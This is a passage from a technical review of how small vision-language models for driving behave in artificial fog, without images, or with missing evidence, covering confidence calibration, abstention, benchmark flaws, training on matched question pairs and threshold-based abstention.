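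The exception was SmolVLM2-2.2B, whose internal confidence fell from 70% on clear photographs to 38% in the thickest fog. Its confidence had fallen halfway at nearly the same visibility as its accuracy. Fauzan and Surya describe the model as under-confident throughout, but their figures show this only down to 15.6 meters. On clear photographs it was right 85% of the time, 15 points above its confidence, but at 1.95 meters its confidence was 13 points above its accuracy. Some excess is hard to avoid at that visibility, because confidence is the largest of the four options' shares, which can't be below 25% and rises with any preference among them.

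Rewording the request for stated confidence did not solve the problem. For two models, the researchers tried a wording that told the model to give a low number if the image was too unclear to be sure. In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B then stated 96% confidence on average, compared with 90% under the original wording. Qwen3-VL-4B lowered its stated confidence without such an instruction, from 95% on clear photographs to 61%. That was still about twice its accuracy, but the drop could be used with a confidence threshold. The study included only one model above the two-billion-parameter class, so it can't show whether size was the reason.

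### The wording of the abstain option

Most of these models abstained when the prompt gave them a suitable option. At 7.8 meters, the four confident models chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% to 97% of the questions. In fog, their abstention reached its halfway point slightly before their accuracy did, with W between −0.21 and −0.06. A model could therefore give a forced answer with 82% confidence and still decline the same question when the prompt included the option that the image was too unclear.

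"I don't know" worked less well for some models. At 7.8 meters, it lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's abstention rate from 85% to 53% and InternVL3.5-2B's from 97% to 85%. The other two models' rates changed by 7 points or less. On the gray image, which contains no objects, Qwen3-VL-2B chose "I don't know" only 45% of the time and named an object more than half the time.

Fauzan and Surya conclude that the abstention option acts as a cue, and that developers therefore have to tune its wording. Their two options differ in length as well as meaning, and only one mentions the image, so the experiment doesn't show which difference matters. It does show that an abstention rate from a single prompt is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

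The more effective wording also led models to decline questions they could answer. At 15.6 meters, Qwen3-VL-4B got 74% right when it had to answer, but abstained on 64% when it was allowed to. It therefore declined at least 38% of all questions despite answering them correctly when it had to. If its errors came from random guesses, lucky guesses would account for only about 9 of those 38 percentage points. SmolVLM2-2.2B was much worse, choosing the "too unclear" option for 96% of the clear photographs. Developers therefore need to test each wording on clear images as well as bad ones, using the model they intend to deploy.

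### Yes/no questions

Many driving questions have yes/no answers, and on these the four confident models almost stopped abstaining. Fauzan and Surya asked questions such as "Is the object inside the red box a bus?" twice for each boxed object, once naming the right object and once naming a wrong one. At 7.8 meters, the four models chose the "too unclear" option for at most 10% of these questions. At 1.95 meters they chose it for at most 1%, and they never chose "I don't know".

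At 1.95 meters, Qwen3-VL-2B, InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B almost always answered "No". They got at most 1% of the questions right when the true answer was "Yes", and at least 99% when it was "No". Their average internal confidence was between 92% and 100%. The models probably treat the lack of a visible bus as evidence that no bus is there, which makes "No" seem a reasonable answer. Fauzan and Surya take the similar view that the question measures whether the model judges the object to be visible, rather than how well calibrated its answer is.

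A driving VLM whose confidence doesn't fall with visibility could answer "Is anyone about to cross?" with a confident "No" in thick fog. An ordinary test might not reveal the problem. If nobody was about to cross in 95% of the test scenes, a model that always said "No" with 95% confidence would have an expected calibration error of 0, even if it could see nothing. A tester therefore needs foggy scenes in which the true answer is "Yes".

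InternVL3.5-2B's stated confidence was one exception. It fell from 94% on clear photographs to 40% in the thickest fog, while the model's internal confidence stayed at 92%, so stated confidence was the better warning for this model and format. Rewriting yes/no questions as identification questions might also help, but road questions would often need "nothing" as an option, which could reintroduce the same problem. The study did not test such an option.

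### Numbered severity levels

Most tests of damaged images grade the damage from 1 to 5, following ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers. Fauzan and Surya converted ImageNet-C's fog levels to visibility in meters. For each photograph, they found the visibility at which their own fog left the same contrast.

| ImageNet-C fog level | Median equivalent visibility | Accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
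| 1 | 110 m | 98% |
| 2 | 82 m | 98% |
| 3 | 67 m | 98% |
| 4 | 65 m | 98% |
| 5 | 55 m | 97% |

Even at level 5, visibility is far greater than the 12 to 16 meters at which accuracy had fallen halfway to chance. All five models stayed within 5 points of their accuracy on clear photographs at every level, so a tester who stopped at level 5 would conclude that they could cope with fog. The tester also could not tell whether confidence falls with accuracy, because accuracy hardly fell.

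The steps between levels are also uneven, since levels 3 and 4 add the same amount of haze and differ only in its texture. The haze doesn't vary with distance, so one level can correspond to very different visibilities in different pictures. Even excluding the highest and lowest tenth of photographs, the equivalent visibility varied by a factor of six to eight within each level. The conversion to visibility is approximate. Fauzan and Surya replaced the measure of contrast they had chosen in advance after seeing that it gave higher visibilities for level 5 than for level 1.

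Meters are easier to interpret, but the 12-to-16-meter range doesn't apply to a road. The median distance in these photographs was about 14 meters by the network's estimate. By the fog equation, a pedestrian 60 meters away would lose as much contrast at a visibility of 54 meters as an object 14 meters away loses at a visibility of 12.4 meters. The pedestrian would also cover fewer pixels, so a model might fail in even lighter fog. A road test should therefore record the distance to the object as well as the visibility. The study has no human results, so it doesn't show how thick the fog would have to be for a person to fail.

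### Other tests with damaged images

Two studies compare small models' internal and stated confidence on photographs of food. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) degraded 100 photographs in six ways, including blur, glare and low light, each at three levels of severity. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition. Its internal confidence, the mean probability of its answer tokens, was much better than its stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Under the strongest glare, AUROC was 0.91 for internal confidence and 0.69 for stated confidence.

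Some of the reported differences are based on very few errors. The model got 99 of 100 clean pictures right, so the internal-confidence AUROC of 0.92 depends on where the single wrong answer ranked. The result for the darkest pictures is based on many more errors and agrees with the fog results. There, accuracy fell by 77 points, internal confidence fell by only 6, and its AUROC dropped to 0.62.

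The second study, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), used the same kind of test on three versions of Qwen2-VL. Two of them store each weight in 4 bits, which saves memory.

| Version | Mean accuracy | Mean AUROC, internal | Mean AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 16-bit | 90.4% | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 2B, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 7B, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Compressing the small model lowered its accuracy by less than 2 points but made its internal confidence much worse at predicting errors. A carmaker that compresses a model to fit the car's computer should therefore retest the model's confidence.

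Ferdous also set each compressed model's threshold so that it answered 90% of the clean pictures, then kept that threshold for the damaged ones. Under the strongest glare, the 7B model answered only 44% and made no errors. The 2B model still answered 65%, and 18% of those answers were wrong. The 7B model's confidence fell when the images got worse, which seems to conflict with the fog results. However, that model was still 80% accurate on even the darkest pictures, so they retained much of the evidence. Fauzan and Surya's models also ranked their answers well in moderate fog, and lost that ability only when almost nothing was visible.

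On the darkest pictures, the 16-bit Qwen2-VL-2B was 22% accurate in the first food study and 60% accurate in the second, although both used the same low-light setting. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because the second study counts a bare food name as an answer even if the model ignores the requested format, and the first describes no such rule. It is therefore uncertain how far accuracy falls in low light.

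In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with 19 kinds of corruption, each at five levels. Their benchmark, Bench-C, compares the probabilities a model gives the answer options before and after corruption. When a model still answered correctly after corruption, its confidence in that answer fell by only about 2 points on average.

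Damage turned 23% of the originally right answers into wrong ones. For these, confidence in the right answer before the damage and confidence in the wrong answer after it added up to 168% on average. Neither can exceed 100%, so confidence in the wrong answers averaged at least 68%. These models often switched to a wrong answer without becoming very unsure.

Sui and colleagues selected questions whose answers tended to change under corruption, so the 23% doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The selection also reduced the share of driving questions. Both Bench-C and *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) grade image corruption by numbered levels, so neither gives a visibility limit in meters. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to driving because it uses driving questions whose images are clean, corrupted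 or missing.

### Real fog, rain and snow

Real weather is patchy and affects each sensor differently, unlike artificial fog, which is even throughout a picture. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 13,000 test questions built from real drives in normal weather, fog, rain, sleet and snow. The model receives a camera image and top-down pictures made from laser-scanner and radar data. Some questions ask whether a given sensor shows an object fully, partly or not at all. Others ask for the safest action when visibility is poor.

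Of the 15 existing models tested, 12 chose the right cautious action more than 90% of the time, but none correctly answered more than 55% of the questions about what each sensor could see. Yan and colleagues conclude that models recognize the need for caution without knowing exactly what is risky. But a model that chose caution by default could also score high. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right action 99.5% of the time and answered the sensor questions correctly only 13.5% of the time, so its caution probably didn't depend on what it could see.

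Gemini-3.1-Pro scored highest among the existing models on the sensor questions, at 54.5%, but it had also helped refine the benchmark's labels and questions, which may have given it an advantage even though people checked the questions afterward. The breakdown by weather also needs care, because two models, Perception-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, have identical figures for all five conditions despite very different scores for each sensor. Yan and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their results can't show whether it falls in real fog.

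Both Fauzan and Surya and Ferdous suggest checking image quality separately before the VLM answers. A program could estimate visibility from the camera image and withhold the question when visibility is too low for the distance involved. The poor scores on the sensor questions are a reason not to have the VLM make this estimate itself. Neither study tested such a check. A single estimate for the whole image would also miss a patch of dirt on the lens that hid only the traffic light.

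## Questions the camera images cannot answer

A model can answer a question about a road scene correctly without using the image. Xie and colleagues, who used the DriveLM dataset to build a benchmark called DriveBench, found that about 79% of DriveLM's answers to questions about the car's own next move are "going ahead", so a model that always gave that answer would be right that often. The wording of a question can also hint at the answer. A model asked how the object at pixel position (480, 520) is moving can tell from the coordinates that the object is near the middle of the picture, and a vehicle there is probably going ahead.

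Accuracy therefore can't show whether a model used the image. Calibration can't either, because a model that always gives the same answer with the same confidence can have an ECE near 0. Testing this requires keeping the question the same and changing the image. The simplest test removes the whole image, and a harder one removes only the part that the question depends on.

### Removing the whole image

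DriveBench has 20,498 questions and 19,200 images. Xie and colleagues used it to test 12 VLMs in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of corruption, and a black image that left the model with only the text. They took the questions from DriveLM but resampled them to make "going ahead" less dominant and dropped some cases that confuse even people.

The questions cover perception, prediction, planning and behavior, as in DriveLM. Perception here includes how objects are moving, and behavior means the car's own future steering and speed. GPT-3.5 graded the answers for correctness, coherence and how well the explanation fit the answer. The table shows the scores for six of the models, first with the clean image and then with the black image.

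| Model | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.4 → 36.5 | 51.3 → 49.1 | 75.8 → 73.2 | 45.4 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.0 → 35.2 | 37.9 → 37.8 | 57.0 → 41.7 | 49.1 → 54.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 30.1 → 17.7 | 49.4 → 5.6 | 61.3 → 53.4 | 51.3 → 39.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32.4 → 33.6 | 45.5 → 48.9 | 53.3 → 34.6 | 54.6 → 20.1 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 16.9 → 8.8 | 44.3 → 4.7 | 68.7 → 65.2 | 42.8 → 27.8 |
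| Dolphins | 9.6 → 11.0 | 32.7 → 40.0 | 52.9 → 61.0 | 8.8 → 11.9 |

Twelve models were tested on four tasks, and in 18 of the 48 combinations the model scored higher with a black image than with the clean one. Dolphins, a driving model, did so on every task. The two sets of scores were close for GPT-4o, but the prediction scores of DriveLM-Agent and Qwen2-VL-72B fell almost to zero with the black image, so Xie and colleagues' description of the scores as closely aligned does not hold for every model. The scores also depend on a grader that rewards coherent explanations, which a model can write without seeing the scene.

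Accuracy on multiple-choice questions avoids that problem.

| | Perception, clean | Perception, black | Behavior, clean | Behavior, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | Not tested | 69.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
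| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 26.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |

We can learn little from the behavior columns, because the models did so badly with the image that removing it could hardly lower their scores. On perception, though, four models were about as accurate with a black image as with a clean one. People got 93% of a sample of these questions right, so the images contained plenty of information that the models didn't turn into right answers.

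The clearest case is LLaVA-1.5, which answered "going ahead" whatever the picture showed. Its 50% accuracy is presumably the share of questions with that answer. GPT-4o scored above 50% even on black images, probably by using the camera name and coordinates in the question. Xie and colleagues plotted Qwen2-VL-7B's black-image answers by object position and found that the model could use these text cues to guess. The choice of questions should, if anything, have helped GPT-4o on clean images, because Xie and colleagues gave priority to questions that it could interpret correctly, as they explain in the first version of the paper.

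A model can answer the same questions twice with equal accuracy but give different answers, because it may get some questions right only the first time and others only the second. A tester should therefore also report how many individual answers changed.

The large drops in accuracy are ambiguous as well. On black images, Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B scored below the 33% expected from random guessing on questions with three options. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this. The models may have favored a wrong option, or they may have declined to choose, which would count as an error. If they declined, the models with the worst scores responded best. The published accuracies aren't enough to tell which happened.

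Another experiment in the same study suggests that refusals lower these scores. When the question mentioned the corruption, for example by referring to a snowy day, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on corrupted images fell by about 20 points on average, and GPT-4o's fell under 14 of the 15 corruptions. Some replies now stated that the image was too unclear to tell how the object was moving. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models can detect corruption but report it only when prompted. However, the word "snowy" could itself have made the models more cautious, even if they had not detected the corruption. Asking about a snowy day while showing a clear image would distinguish the two explanations.

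How much accuracy falls without an image depends on the questions and the prompt. In *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of driving knowledge from different regions, three stronger models lost 11 to 17 points without the image but only 1 to 4 when it was blurred. LLaVA-1.6-7B changed by no more than about two points in either case. The no-image prompt told the models to use general knowledge and output only a letter, so the test measured how well they guessed, not whether they would refuse. Outside driving, *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports losses of 34 to 61 points on the easiest version of its questions, so it is possible to write questions that models can rarely answer from the text alone.

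### Yes/no answers and changed weather

*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open models with two to eight billion parameters on driving decisions, using 520 images and 26,788 yes/no question-answer pairs. A program derived the correct answers from existing annotations. A typical question is whether the driver should turn on the headlights. In the no-image test, the model received a blank picture.

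Gangisetty and colleagues describe the no-image results in their main text but don't give accuracies there. Some models gave firm driving recommendations without any visual evidence, and others refused inconsistently. "Confident" in this study refers to the tone of the replies, because the researchers did not measure the models' confidence.

The researchers give fuller results for real images. The table covers the weather questions, and its last column shows how often a model changed its answer when the researchers added fog, rain or snow to a clear scene.

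| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when the answer is yes | Accuracy when the answer is no | Answers that changed with the weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1% | 76.0% | 46.5% | 13.4% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7% | 67.8% | 65.8% | 39.3% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7% | 43.8% | 85.8% | 28.1% |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8% | 85.8% | 67.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 79.0% | 34.2% |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3% | 74.5% | 81.5% | 32.6% |

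PaliGemma and SmolVLM had the same overall accuracy, but SmolVLM was heavily biased toward "no" and missed more than half of the cases where the answer was "yes". Moondream was biased toward "yes", and its accuracy was only 37% on clear days, when the driver needs few precautions. Its bias was even stronger on a separate set of nuScenes questions about junctions. It said "yes" to 92% of the questions where that was correct and to about 86% of those where it was wrong, so its answers depended very little on the truth.

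A model biased toward "yes" may still be using the image. InternVL3 also favors "yes" on the weather questions, but it answered "yes" to 86% of them when that was correct and only 33% when it was wrong. This 53-point gap means that something in the question or image affected its answers. Moondream's gap on the junction questions was only 6 points.

Gangisetty and colleagues also asked negated versions of the weather questions. Five of the six models answered between 37% and 52% of these correctly, while Qwen2.5-VL answered 73% correctly. If a model answers "yes" to both "Should the driver stop?" and "Should the driver not stop?", one of the answers must be wrong. Developers can check for such contradictions without labeling the images.

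The changed-weather test started with 24 clear daytime scenes. The researchers added fog and rain with physics-based models and snow with an image generator, and tried to leave the rest of each scene unchanged. On average, the six models changed 29% of their answers, which Gangisetty and colleagues regard as low. However, some answers should stay the same. Fog may be a reason to turn on the headlights, but it doesn't change the color of a traffic light. The measure also counts changes from right to wrong, so a model that answered at random would score about 50% and appear more responsive than all six. PaliGemma's 39%, the highest score, could come from good judgment or from instability. A better measure would credit a model for changing its answer when the right answer changes and for keeping it otherwise.

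InternVL3's overall rate of 27.9% is lower than its rates for fog, rain and snow, which range from 28.8% to 31.5%. The overall figure must cover a different set of pairs or be wrong.

The study also drops replies that its program can't read as "yes" or "no", which is a more serious problem for measuring abstention. Suppose two models each receive 100 questions with a blank picture. One answers all of them and gets 70 right. The other replies "I cannot tell" to 90, answers ten and gets seven right. The study would report 70% accuracy for both. Moondream often gave unclear replies to the junction questions, so its accuracy there covers only part of the test. Testers should report the share of questions that a model got right, got wrong and declined to answer in each condition.

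### Models that refuse everything

If a test gives credit for abstention and every question is unanswerable, a model could get a perfect score by refusing every time. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading such a test can be. It contains 1,500 questions about 300 pictures of impossible objects, hybrids of animals and machines, and fictional characters. One question asks what a mechanical horse consumes to keep its machinery running. None of the pictures are road scenes.

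The study also included 1,000 answerable questions about ordinary photographs to test whether models abstained selectively. The small open model LLaVA-7B abstained on 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, the highest rate of the four models, but also on 97.2% of the answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 60% of the unanswerable questions, the lowest rate, but on only 15% of the answerable ones. Without the answerable questions, LLaVA would have looked like the best model in the study, even though it abstained about equally often whether or not a question had an answer.

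The prompt probably caused much of LLaVA's behavior. The instructions were to write only an option number, and to write 5 if the question seemed unanswerable. This version of the test had no other options, so 5 was the only number available. When Saadat and colleagues added four wrong options, LLaVA abstained on at most 4% of the questions in any category. As in the fog experiments, the form of the abstention option had a large effect.

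The unanswerable questions in this comparison come with strange or fictional pictures and the answerable controls with ordinary photographs, so a model could tell them apart by picture style. Such a model might fail to abstain when an ordinary road photograph lacks one necessary detail. The best control is the same question about the same scene, with the missing evidence restored.

### The same question with and without its evidence

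Nguyen and colleagues built DriveAnswer, a benchmark of 20,151 questions about nuScenes scenes. Each question has a strong version that includes the evidence needed to answer it and a weak version that leaves some of that evidence out. The researchers did not blur or darken any images.

One of the questions is "Is the pedestrian stationary or moving throughout the sequence?" Suppose that the pedestrian is walking. The pair then works as follows:

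1. The dataset's records of the pedestrian's position over time give the answer, "moving". The model never sees these records.
2. The question requires pictures from several moments in which the same pedestrian is identifiable.
3. The strong version supplies a main frame and others from nearby moments. The model should answer "moving".
4. The weak version supplies the main frame but not the others that would reveal the movement. The pedestrian may still be in plain view, but the model should abstain.

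The pedestrian is moving in both versions, but the evidence is weaker in one. A model that answers "moving" in the weaker version fails, even though the answer is true. This rule is strict, because a single photograph of someone in mid-stride is evidence of movement, and "probably moving, 80%" might be more useful to a car than a refusal. The benchmark tests only whether a model can recognize that it lacks proof, so it doesn't measure how well the model assigns probabilities to good guesses.

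Other questions need different evidence. Some ask where an object is relative to the car or to a feature such as a walkway, and others ask how the distance between two road users changes. Two kinds ask whether another camera or another moment reveals an object that the main frame doesn't show well enough. Among the questions in these six groups that have target objects, 60% of the weak versions still show every target, so a model can't pass by checking only whether the object is there.

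To check the labels, a reviewer looked at 120 pairs. The reviewer agreed that the strong version was sufficient in 117 pairs and that the weak version was insufficient in 117, though not necessarily the same ones.

Three scores describe how a model handles the pairs:

- **Pair success** is the share of questions on which the model gives the right answer to the strong version and abstains on the weak one.
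- **Unsupported commitment** is the share of weak versions that the model answers.
- **Unnecessary abstention** is the share of strong versions on which the model abstains.

A model that always answered would have 100% unsupported commitment, and one that never answered would have 100% unnecessary abstention. Both would have a pair success of 0, so pair success is much harder to inflate than accuracy or abstention alone. The other two scores show which kind of error caused a failure.

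### Accuracy with evidence and pair success

Nguyen and colleagues tested five general models, without further training, on the 2,830 main test questions. The "expected" column, which is not from their paper, is each model's accuracy on strong versions multiplied by its abstention rate on weak ones. This is the pair success we would expect if accuracy and abstention were unrelated.

| Model | Right with evidence | Abstains without it | Unnecessary abstention | Expected pair success | Actual pair success |
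|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 69.5% | 6.5% | 46.8% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 49.3% | 11.8% | 27.0% | 17.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 44.1% | 13.2% | 24.4% | 13.7% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 41.0% | 17.4% | 22.0% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5% | 29.3% | 6.6% | 11.6% | 8.6% |

Gemma did best on every measure of answering in the table, but it handled both versions correctly on fewer than half the questions. It answered 30% of the weak versions, compared with 71% for LLaVA-OneVision.

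Actual pair success is below the expected value for all five models. Each model was therefore more likely to answer without evidence on the questions it got right with evidence than on its other questions. A careful model would do the opposite, because understanding what a question requires should help it both abstain when the evidence is missing and answer correctly when it is there.

Most of this gap comes from differences between kinds of question. On motion questions, Qwen was right 83.2% of the time with evidence but abstained only 1.7% of the time without it. Its pair success was 1.08%, or 12 of 1,109 questions. On spatial questions, its accuracy was 31.2% and its abstention rate was 92.2%. Multiplying Qwen's overall rates combines high accuracy on one kind of question with high abstention on another, although the model rarely had both on the same kind.

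Repeating the multiplication within each of the six kinds of question and averaging the results, weighted by the size of each kind, gives a fairer expectation. It is 44.7% for Gemma, 18.5% for Qwen, 16.3% for InternVL, 15.6% for Molmo and 10.4% for LLaVA-OneVision. These are much closer to the actual results, so for every model but LLaVA-OneVision, most of the shortfall comes from differences between kinds of question. The models seem to generally answer some kinds and decline others, whatever evidence they receive. A small shortfall remains within the kinds, which suggests that the wording of individual questions has a similar effect.

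Motion questions make up 39% of the test, so they strongly affect the overall scores. Even Gemma answered 55% of them without the necessary frames, and the other four models answered at least 95%. The models probably inferred movement from a single picture, as people often do. The benchmark counts these answers as errors even when they are correct, so the 55% doesn't show how often a car would receive false information. The accuracy of these answers would help show whether they were informed guesses or default responses.

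The two groups about recovering a hidden object have a different limitation, which is that they test whether a model abstains but not whether it can answer correctly. On the strong versions, every model's accuracy and unnecessary abstention add up to 100%, so no model that answered was ever wrong. These questions seem to have only one possible answer other than abstaining. There are only 230 of them, so they don't dominate the result.

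Nguyen and colleagues also asked the models, in separate calls, to draw boxes around the objects each question concerned. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the reference box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. On motion questions, Qwen located every required object 52% of the time, but its pair success was only 1%. It could often locate the pedestrian and still fail to recognize that a single frame didn't show whether the pedestrian was moving. A system that accepted an answer whenever the model could locate the object would accept many of these errors.

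Gemma achieved pair success and located every object on 21.6% of all questions, compared with 7.5% for Qwen. The other three models almost never drew an accurate box, even though they could usually tell whether an object was present. Their scores are so close to zero that the coordinate format may have been part of the problem.

A seventh group of questions asks whether the car should proceed, slow down or stop. Without the frames that show how the scene developed, four models chose an action every time and LLaVA-OneVision did so 98% of the time. The reference answers come from fixed rules, such as a stopping distance of 8 meters, and use frames from after the moment of decision, so the group tests reasoning about a recorded scene rather than live driving. The results still suggest that models may be least willing to abstain when the question asks for an action.

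### Training on matched pairs

Nguyen and colleagues then trained Gemma and Qwen on 13,215 pairs from other scenes. In each pair, the target was the right answer for the strong version and an abstention for the weak version. A second training run, starting from each original model, also taught it to locate the objects. The researchers updated only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory.

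| Model and training | Right with evidence | Unsupported commitment | Unnecessary abstention | Pair success | Pair success with all objects located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 67.3% | 30.4% | 6.5% | 44.4% | 21.6% |
| Gemma, answers and abstentions | 81.5% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 81.2% | 42.8% |
| Gemma, also locating objects | 82.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 82.1% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, none | 54.8% | 50.7% | 11.8% | 17.4% | 7.5% |
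| Qwen, answers and abstentions | 84.2% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 82.9% | 39.0% |
| Qwen, also locating objects | 82.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 81.7% | 62.3% |

Training almost eliminated unsupported answers. It also reduced unnecessary abstention, so the models did not just learn to refuse more often. The improvement is far too large to be explained by the choice of test scenes. Resampling whole scenes gave a 95% interval of 78.1% to 85.7% for Gemma's pair success after the second kind of training.

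A third kind of training compared the two versions directly. It penalized the model unless its support for the right answer rose when the evidence was present and its support for abstention rose when the evidence was missing. This made no clear difference, as Gemma's pair success was only 0.4 points higher than without the comparison (interval −0.5 to 1.3). Showing the model both versions with the right targets seems to have been enough.

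The training did much less for questions that a model lacked the skill to answer. With full evidence, Gemma still got 46% of the questions about changing relations between road users wrong after the first kind of training, and it abstained on only 1.6% of them. Its training target was always an answer when the evidence was sufficient, so the training did not teach it to abstain when a question was too hard. A vehicle that relied on every answer from this model would be protected from errors caused by missing evidence but not from those caused by lack of skill, so it would still need a confidence score for the questions that the model answered.

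### Evidence or the number of pictures

The trained models may have learned to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, or only to recognize the weak version of a question. For motion questions, the strong version includes frames from several moments and the weak version withholds them. The model also receives the camera and time of each image, so it could tell the versions apart with a rule such as "abstain if all the images are from one moment," without understanding a pedestrian's movement.

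Three of the benchmark's checks bear on this, but none rules it out. In one, Nguyen and colleagues gave the untrained Gemma the questions and the camera and time labels, but no images. It got only 3.3% of the strong versions right and abstained on 96%. The text and labels alone were therefore not enough for the untrained model to answer, and it could recognize a complete lack of images. The trained Gemma may still have used the labels, because training could have taught it what they predict, and this control was run only before training.

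The second check was a rule that answered whenever hidden annotations marked the relevant objects as visible. It achieved a pair success of 37%, and a stricter version reached 44%. The trained models exceeded 80%, so they must have used more than object visibility. But neither rule tested the most important shortcut here, which is using the number of images or when they were taken.

The third check concerned how the pairs were made. The researchers required that removing irrelevant pictures not turn a sufficient set into an insufficient one. This requirement protects the labels but doesn't test whether a trained model follows the same principle. If most of the weak versions in training had fewer pictures, the model could still learn to abstain when given fewer pictures.

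The results by question type fit the shortcut well, since a model that relied on the set of pictures would be expected to do best where whole moments or views were missing. After the first kind of training, Gemma abstained on every weak version in the four groups that depend on extra moments or cameras, and on at most 1.6% of the strong versions in any of them. It abstained unnecessarily more often on spatial questions (6% of strong versions) and map questions (10%). The four groups could also be easier for a legitimate reason, because the need for a second frame is obvious once a model has learned that movement takes time.

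The results on the decision questions are more suspicious. In a separate training run that included them, Qwen abstained on all the weak versions and answered 76% of the strong ones correctly, but always answering "slow" would have scored 77%. After the same training, Gemma abstained just as reliably but got only 63% right. Both models separated the two versions perfectly but did no better than a constant answer on the decision itself. This is much easier to explain if they had learned to recognize a missing sequence than if their abstention came from a detailed understanding of the evidence.

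Further tests could distinguish the two explanations. A tester could repeat the single frame in a weak motion question until it has as many pictures and time labels as the strong version. A model that understands the evidence should still abstain. The tester could also remove an unnecessary picture from a strong version, and the model should still answer. In a third test, the tester could keep the full sequence but hide the pedestrian in all but one frame.

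The last case is the closest to driving. When a truck blocks a traffic light, the car's cameras still supply the usual number of pictures with the usual labels, so a model that had learned to abstain only when pictures were missing would answer. The fine-tuning results are strong evidence that a small amount of training can change when a driving VLM abstains. But a developer should repeat the test with complete camera input and a hidden object before relying on the model to abstain when its view is blocked.

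## Abstaining by threshold and answering with a set

A rule applied to the confidence of each answer can catch some of the errors that remain after training on matched pairs. The simplest rule is a threshold below which the model abstains. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of candidate answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate.

### Coverage and selective risk

With a threshold γ, the system passes on an answer if its confidence is at least γ and abstains otherwise. Two numbers describe the result:

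Coverage(γ) = answers with confidence of at least γ / all questions

Selective risk(γ) = wrong answers with confidence of at least γ / answers with confidence of at least γ

Raising the threshold γ lowers coverage, and also lowers risk if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. The curve for model B from the scoring examples has two points, 30% error at 100% coverage and 10% error at 60% coverage.

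Like AUROC, the curve measures discrimination. Calibration matters when an engineer treats the threshold as the probability that an answer is correct. Model B's answers at 0.95 are wrong 10% of the time, twice the 5% expected from a calibrated model.

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) applied this way of testing to questions about images in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*. They tested four models on VQA v2, a large set of questions about everyday photographs. The table shows how many questions the most accurate model, CLIP-ViL, could answer at different limits on the error rate. CLIP-ViL was 70% accurate when it answered every question.

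| Error allowed | Coverage, using the top answer's probability | Coverage, using a trained selector | Coverage with perfect abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.8% | 15.7% | 65.7% |
| 5% | 34.1% | 37.9% | 71.9% |
| 10% | 54.0% | 55.8% | 77.8% |
| 20% | 82.3% | 82.7% | 87.5% |

The selector is a small extra network that predicts how correct an answer is. Its inputs are the answer probabilities and the model's internal representations of the image, the question and the two combined. It helped most at the strictest error limit, where it more than doubled coverage. When the selector used only the image or only the question, the model could answer almost nothing at 1% error.

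A more accurate model did not always answer more questions under a strict error limit. ViLBERT was 2.5 points less accurate than CLIP-ViL, but it answered slightly more questions at 1% error when both used the top answer's probability to decide whether to abstain. Whitehead and colleagues also propose a score that subtracts a chosen penalty for each wrong answer. With a penalty 100 times the reward for a right answer, CLIP-ViL with the selector answered only 11% of the questions. These models are several generations old, so the percentages don't apply to current VLMs, but a carmaker should expect the last few errors to be the hardest to remove.

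### Choosing the threshold

Srinivasan and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the most coverage while keeping the error rate within a limit r on a calibration set, which is a set of questions with known answers. In practice, a developer can do this as follows:

1. Collect questions that played no part in training the model or any selector.
2. Record the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer is right.
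3. Sort the answers from highest to lowest confidence, and calculate the error rate from the top of the list down to each confidence value.
4. Take the lowest confidence at which this error rate is still within the limit.
5. Fix that threshold, then measure coverage and risk on a separate test set.

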